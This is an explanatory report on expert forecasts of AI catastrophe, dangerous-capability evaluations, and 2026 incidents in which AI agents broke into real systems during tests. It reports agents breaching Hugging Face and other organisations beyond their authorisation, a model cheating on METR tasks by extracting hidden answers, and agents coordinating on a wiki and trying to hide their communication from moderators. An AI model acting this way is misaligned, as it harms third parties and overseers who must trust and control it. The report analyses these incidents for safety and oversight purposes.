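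The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and asked for separate estimates depending on how quickly AI improves by 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical work.

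These figures are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts results, which have no deadline and include permanent disempowerment without mass death. But they show how much an expert's estimate of risk depends on how fast they expect AI to advance. Two people could agree on the danger of very powerful AI and still give quite different answers to a general question about risk because only one of them expects it soon.

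Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about the risk of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public's figure was 35%. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and people can want testing for those dangers without believing that AI will cause extinction.

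### Warnings from inside the companies

The highest estimates tend to come from people who work on AI safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as people intend (alignment), then put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

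Others were much more worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving gave no time limit, while Williams's figure was for the next three years and assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

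Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they cover different periods and conditions, and they don't come from a representative group. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading laboratories and had published 12 when the Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, described the series. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Unlike most academics, the interviewees have seen unreleased systems and the pressures around them. But many joined safety teams because they already thought AI was dangerous.

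### What the open letters asked for

Collective statements are a different kind of evidence from surveys. They name people who will take a public position, but nobody knows how many others read the text and declined to sign. The demands have also varied a good deal:

- **March 2023, the pause letter.** The Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, signed it, as did Elon Musk. The letter also wanted independent outside experts to audit shared safety rules. No leading laboratory paused in response.
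- **May 2023, the extinction statement.** A single sentence placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It proposed no policy, which made it easier for them to sign.
- **October 2025, the superintelligence statement.** This called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not.
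- **July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier".** More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed this statement about the speed of development. Their jobs depend on the industry, so they had more to lose than most earlier signatories.
- **September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier".** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote this essay alone. He proposed evaluators working inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed that the pace should slow.

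Between 2023 and 2026, calls for restraint spread from academics and campaigners to AI companies' own staff and leaders. This shows a real change in who will make such calls publicly, but it is weaker evidence that the average researcher has changed their mind, because the signatories were self-selected and signed statements with different demands. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes the 2023 extinction statement and examines why other experts reject its premise. Its survey found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. This might explain some of their calm, but people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to read about it.

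### The case against alarm

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mainly from text and lack even a cat's understanding of the physical world. He also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would want power, arguing that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and that engineers don't need to build it into machines. He thinks AI will become safe the way aircraft did, through gradual improvement of real designs.

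Safety researchers reply that a machine could be dangerous without any urge to dominate, because gaining access to more computers or avoiding being switched off would help with almost any goal. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, mainly to find out how the test was scored, according to the investigation that SMARTmania describes. The agents pursued a narrow goal by harmful means, but nobody has shown that such behaviour would grow into a threat to humanity. LeCun could fairly answer that these systems were badly designed and that better ones would behave differently.

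The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models are unreliable because they make confident mistakes and cope badly with situations unlike their training data. He does not think making them larger will fix this. If he is right, the most extreme forecasts depend on abilities that current methods will not produce. But an unreliable system can still do great damage if someone connects it to a power grid or a weapon. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter and has long supported regulation.

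The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Even if AI models improve quickly in the laboratory, they argue, hospitals, banks and governments will take years to change how they work, and longer where mistakes can kill. That gives people time to find faults, write rules and limit what the systems may do. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little unless someone gives it money, machinery or authority, and companies can use audits, monitoring and restricted access to limit its power.

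This argument works well against predictions of sudden change across the whole economy, but less well against dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so the attack did not depend on other institutions adopting them. A terrorist with a dangerous model would not need to wait for wide adoption either. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences against such attacks, for example in computer security and public health, than rely on controls over the models. Defenders would still have to improve at least as fast as the models.

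They have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a tested theory from which to calculate the chance of one. AI Impacts largely accepts this, calling researchers' forecasts rough estimates that nobody should treat as highly reliable. It replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because deciding to leave a technology alone also rests on a guess about its dangers. That is a reason to investigate the risk, but not to treat 5% and 10% as measurements.

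Sceptics who expect AI to behave like other technologies can still support outside testing, since other technologies are inspected too. In September 2026 Narayanan signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter asking all frontier companies to admit independent evaluators. Hinton, Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns that superintelligence could escape human control, also signed it.

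### Do company leaders gain from talk of danger?

Some critics suspect that warnings from AI companies are a form of advertising, since a product described as powerful enough to end the world may attract investors and customers. Strict rules can also protect a rich company from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply, and talk of future catastrophe may draw attention away from complaints about copyright or jobs. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

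In the post reproduced by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt" and said that executives tended to soften their language in public to sound sensible. His resignation makes this somewhat more credible, since he no longer had a salary to protect and, according to NDTV, left before his equity in Anthropic vested.

Company leaders have accepted some costs too. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back its Mythos model earlier in 2026. *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, says that OpenAI postponed a more powerful model in September and that Anthropic reportedly planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks". Such warnings could put off investors, but lawyers also favour them because they help protect a company if investors later sue.

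None of these sacrifices proves that the leaders are sincere. A company might delay an unreliable model just to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and both companies kept releasing other models in competition with each other. Irving objects that the leaders present the race as a coordination problem when either company could stop on its own. According to Kokotajlo, their usual defence is that they are the good side and that things would be worse if they stopped. They may sincerely believe this, but the belief is also convenient because it lets them stay in the race while warning about it.

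The advertising theory explains the surveys less well. Researchers gave a median of 5% in 2016, years before ChatGPT, when there was little to advertise. In 2023, the medians for university and industry researchers were both at least 5%, and most respondents had no frontier model to sell. Commercial interest may well affect when executives speak and which remedies they prefer, but it cannot explain a worry that many people outside their companies had first.

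## What do tests and trials show about dangerous capabilities?

Tests show that the best models of 2026 can complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and that some can take over a small, undefended computer network. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from AI help, but it was too small to rule one out, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

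### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Time horizon matters for catastrophic risk because a long cyberattack or research project takes many connected steps, and a model that fails after ten minutes can't complete either on its own.

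METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model try each task six times. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that completed 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks would have a time horizon of one hour.

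A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, not to how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

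| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |

These figures are not perfectly comparable, because METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected a calculation error in March. Both changes are far too small to explain a rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, which is about eight doublings in three years.

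In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6's horizon was already estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

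The range is so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a single faulty task or lucky run can change the result a lot. When a model completes nearly every task, its success rate does not fall to 50% within the range METR can test, so the estimate depends on extrapolating beyond that range. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

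Cheating has made the problem worse. In June METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

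METR released a new set of results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

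Developers can train a model most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code that either runs or fails, and METR's original tasks are of this kind. Real work usually can't be checked this way, and METR says that models do substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of their work. METR's tasks also need no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need far less time.

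Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the gap between benchmark and workplace performance from figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated, not measured, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests. But even a large error would leave a big gap. So although time horizons are good evidence that models are improving quickly, they don't reliably show how long a real job a model can do.

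### AI research inside Anthropic

Many safety researchers worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, since each improved model could help build the next one faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls a METR report of 5 November the most influential new evidence behind that worry. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much its models were speeding up its work.

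METR concluded that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. People still directed the research and mainly used the models as assistants.

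In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but people often misjudge how long a task would have taken them without help. Even if the figure is accurate, overall progress could have only doubled, since not everyone used that model and research also involves waiting for experiments.

Outsiders cannot properly check the main conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training does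 not fully address their point, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but it is much harder for outsiders to assess the evidence that AI is the main reason.

### Simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

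AISI built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones" because real attackers have to combine many skills and a puzzle tests only one. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

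In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished one of AISI's ranges in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference from the earlier version could be chance on its own, because two models that both finish about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to complete, so the improvement is probably real. It came from an update to an existing model, so testers who examine one version may underestimate the next, even if the name stays the same.

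The range was much easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, whereas a real attacker has to find a way in. Nobody was watching for intruders, the network lacked common defensive software, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty. In a real company, a careless step might lead the security team to disconnect the machine before the attacker could finish. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

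In another respect the test may have understated the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing power might do better.

AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, using shorter tasks and requiring 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. However, AISI has the same difficulty as METR. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

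Some people think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair reply to the claim that Mythos was unique, although GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" only half as often as the newer Mythos. But it gives little reason to worry less about hacking, since it would mean that two companies had such a model.

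### The biology trial

AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biology, including questions about how to fix a failed experiment. But making a virus also requires keeping cells alive, handling tiny volumes of liquid and noticing when something looks wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work.

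Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble specified pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

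Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

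Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks, which included measuring liquids and a final analysis. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Within that interval, AI help could have reduced a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers planned this analysis only after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

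The AI group was no more likely to complete the sequence, so the trial does not show that AI makes novices dangerous. The tasks were also easier than a real attempt, because the laboratory was already equipped, the researchers supplied the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one continuous project.

The trial also does not show that AI is safe. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and sized the trial to detect that gap. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. A finding of "no significant difference" was likely even if AI helped substantially. The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

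The age of the models is another limit. Participants used systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. METR's time horizon grew about ninefold between o3 and Mythos Preview. That growth was on software tasks, and nobody knows how much of it carries over to guiding a beginner through hands-on work, but it makes a mid-2025 result a poor guide to late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. However, they had switched off the models' safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the small benefit.

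Two organisations that funded the trial, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum's members sell AI models and would benefit from a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the funders had no authority over the design.

Hong and colleagues write that governments and companies regard AI-assisted biology as one of the most important emerging risks, and that researchers have done little to find out whether high scores on written tests lead to better work in a laboratory. Their sources for both points include the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by Yoshua Bengio.

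### Thresholds declared by developers

Developers also announce when a model has reached one of the capability thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. Each company wrote its own thresholds and decided whether its model met them.

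Outsiders contributed to the assessment of Opus 5.5, but not to that decision. METR (2026) tested the model for ten business days, without payment, to see whether it would greatly accelerate AI research. METR says it did not intend its work to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. Its summary in Anthropic's system card is therefore not evidence for the conclusion on biological weapons.

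METR gave its own opinion that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but it also tells the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Thresholds can leave a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, but "dramatic" has no obvious cut-off, so careful people could disagree about the same evidence. Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote after reading METR's November report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

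A company's announcement that its model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold is usually more believable than an announcement that it has not. Reaching a threshold tends to bring expensive safeguards and limits on who may use the model, so the company has a reason not to report it. The publicity might be worth something, but probably less than the lost sales. Outside confirmation is more valuable when a company reports that a model falls short of a threshold, because that finding lets the company sell the model with fewer restrictions.

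### From a test result to real harm

Even if a model can complete AISI's 32-step attack, it will cause serious harm only if several other conditions are met, and the test does not show that any of them are.

To cause harm, a model's ability has to work outside the test. Hacking requires getting past defenders who notice intruders and respond, and biology requires materials and equipment as well as advice. METR's results on judgement and Naam's figures from inside companies both suggest that models lose much of their advantage when work is messy.

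Testers often remove a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, but a criminal normally faces refusals, monitoring and restricted access. These protections disappear if someone steals the model or a competitor releases an equally capable one without safeguards. A dangerous ability may therefore do no harm for a year and then become available to anyone.

The model also has to make a difference. If an attacker could have succeeded with a search engine and an experienced friend, AI did not cause the harm. The biology trial tests this directly because it has a comparison group, which the cyber ranges lack. AISI's estimate that a person would need 20 hours suggests that AI mainly saves skilled labour. That could still matter a great deal, because a criminal who cannot hire ten experts might be able to run ten copies of a model instead.

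Finally, an attack succeeds only if defenders fail to stop it. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and AISI reports that some already do. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly organisations install repairs, which no test of a model can measure. Even a successful attack may not be a catastrophe. Taking over one small company's network harms few people, and causing mass casualties or enormous economic loss would require compromising a critical target or a very large number of ordinary ones.

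Each extra condition lowers the chance that a given model will cause a catastrophe. But the conditions are not independent, because a more capable model may be better at both breaking in and evading defenders. Attackers can also try many times and need to succeed only once. If a model scores poorly on a test, that does not guarantee it is safe, because the testers may have used too little computing power or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

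Mythos Preview attacked AISI's simulated network because AISI told it to. To cause harm without a human attacker, a model that escaped human control would have to take such actions without being asked. The evidence on whether models do this comes mostly from what AI agents did by accident in 2026.

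## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems that no human had chosen as targets, and some continued after noting in their written reasoning that a target was real or off limits. The known damage was limited, and there is little sign that the agents aimed to hurt anyone. But in several cases, months passed before the victims or the public heard about the break-ins.

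### The incidents and their dates

Most of the dates below come from the companies, mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The last column gives the time from the event to public disclosure unless otherwise noted.

| Event | What happened | Who found it | Affected party learned | Public learned | Delay |
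|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September | 9 September | Over 7 months |
| From April | Three Claude models breached three organisations | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| About two months, including June | OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | The wiki's moderators, by June | By June | Early September | At least 2 months |
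| 18 June | An OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI learned of it in August | 10 September | By November | 84 days to the government |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | Within days | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| 28 July | Agents in a UK AISI test acted without permission on the live internet | AISI | n/a | 4 August | 7 days |
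| Before late August | A Meta model hacked a real system during testing | Meta | n/a | By 26 August | n/a |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI, within minutes | n/a | By 25 September | About 5 days |

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five data sets that seemed related to the test they were taking.

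Anthropic's models did less damage. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs of AISI's test, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). In the worst case, according to the website Rankiteo, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

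There may be more cases than those made public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company made only 27 cases public but told investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that not all of these were successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims.

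### Why the delays matter more than the damage

A company can repair a server or change a stolen password only once it knows about the break-in. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not know for at least six weeks. After it found out in August, it took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. More thorough checking could shorten the first delay, and a duty to report would address the second.

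Anthropic's cases show how easily a break-in can go unnoticed. Neither of the two organisations it contacted in July had detected anything. Anthropic had started looking only because OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had discovered itself. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert, the April breach might still be unknown.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, also missed the January case. The company discovered the case in August, when it found the missing records while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

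OpenAI had information that it failed to act on. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which it was not using on those tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

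In the wiki case, OpenAI may have kept quiet about an incident it knew of. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits to the wiki by AI agents, which shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

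European Union law sets a general deadline of 15 days for reporting serious incidents, and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when.

These delays are a stronger argument for outside checks than the damage is. A hacked server is mainly a reason to improve security, which a company can do on its own. But if the company controls all the records, outsiders cannot tell whether it has looked for other cases or reported the ones it found. A tester who visits for two weeks before a release would probably have missed most of these incidents, because finding them requires ongoing access to records of what agents do inside the company.

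Quick disclosure also has a drawback. Anthropic published its first account within a week of finding the three breaches and later withdrew that account's main explanation.

### Unauthorised action, intent and catastrophe

The incidents show that capable agents can take harmful, unauthorised actions on real systems. AISI's earlier simulations had left this uncertain, partly because nobody was defending the simulated network. Hugging Face had a working security team, but agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days.

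The incidents do not establish that the agents intended harm. OpenAI's agents were looking for a way to pass ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were attempting.

However, an agent can be dangerous without malice. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that it still served the goal. Other agents refused to take part, so the behaviour was not inevitable. Anthropic could say that its models had worked alone and had not hidden what they did, but OpenAI's agents cooperated across separate tests. On the German wiki, these agents tried to keep communicating out of sight after moderators began deleting their pages.

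Dario Amodei forecast in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They would have to defeat many defenders at once, including some with similar AI tools. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to detect and reconstruct the intrusion. The July attack makes Amodei's scenario more plausible, but a breach at one company isn't enough to determine how likely it is.

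People may also now suspect AI when something else is to blame. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the problems at the regulator, the bank and Microsoft came from a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

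### Were badly configured tests to blame?

Anthropic's first explanation was mostly reassuring. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor Irregular had left the test machines online. The models were assigned to break into a fictional target and appeared to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore called the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models.

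The fact that safeguards were missing supports this view. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards on its released models, and said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found in later tests that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

The misconfiguration cannot explain the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet and they got out anyway. It does not explain the AISI incident either, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

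In September Anthropic also said of its own cases that it had been wrong to make such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions, and only unmistakable evidence made it stop. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

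Another model had stopped its attack on its own after recognising that the target was real, which Anthropic at first saw as encouraging. But in most reruns, the model continued the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

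In AISI's tests of OpenAI's models, however, the newer model behaved worse. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off in a fully simulated test, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results give no general reason to expect newer models to behave better.

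Both explanations are partly right. Anthropic still thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline. But fixing the test environment does not remove a model's tendency to take harmful shortcuts, which could reappear wherever another safeguard fails.

### The risk created by testing itself

The break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's four incidents and the AISI case all happened during tests meant to make AI safer. Testers remove safeguards, tell a model to attack something and run it many times, often before anyone knows how capable it is. This is a sensible way to measure hacking ability, but it is dangerous if the model can reach real systems.

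Unsolvable tasks add to the danger. Before the July attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution kept looking for other ways to succeed.

Sending a model to an outside tester creates another place where containment can fail. The same contractor built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. AISI's case shows that a government tester can also lose control of a test. More outside testing could therefore cause more incidents unless testers improve their security.

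Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of rules. They should:

- keep tests off the internet by default, and check this before each evaluation;
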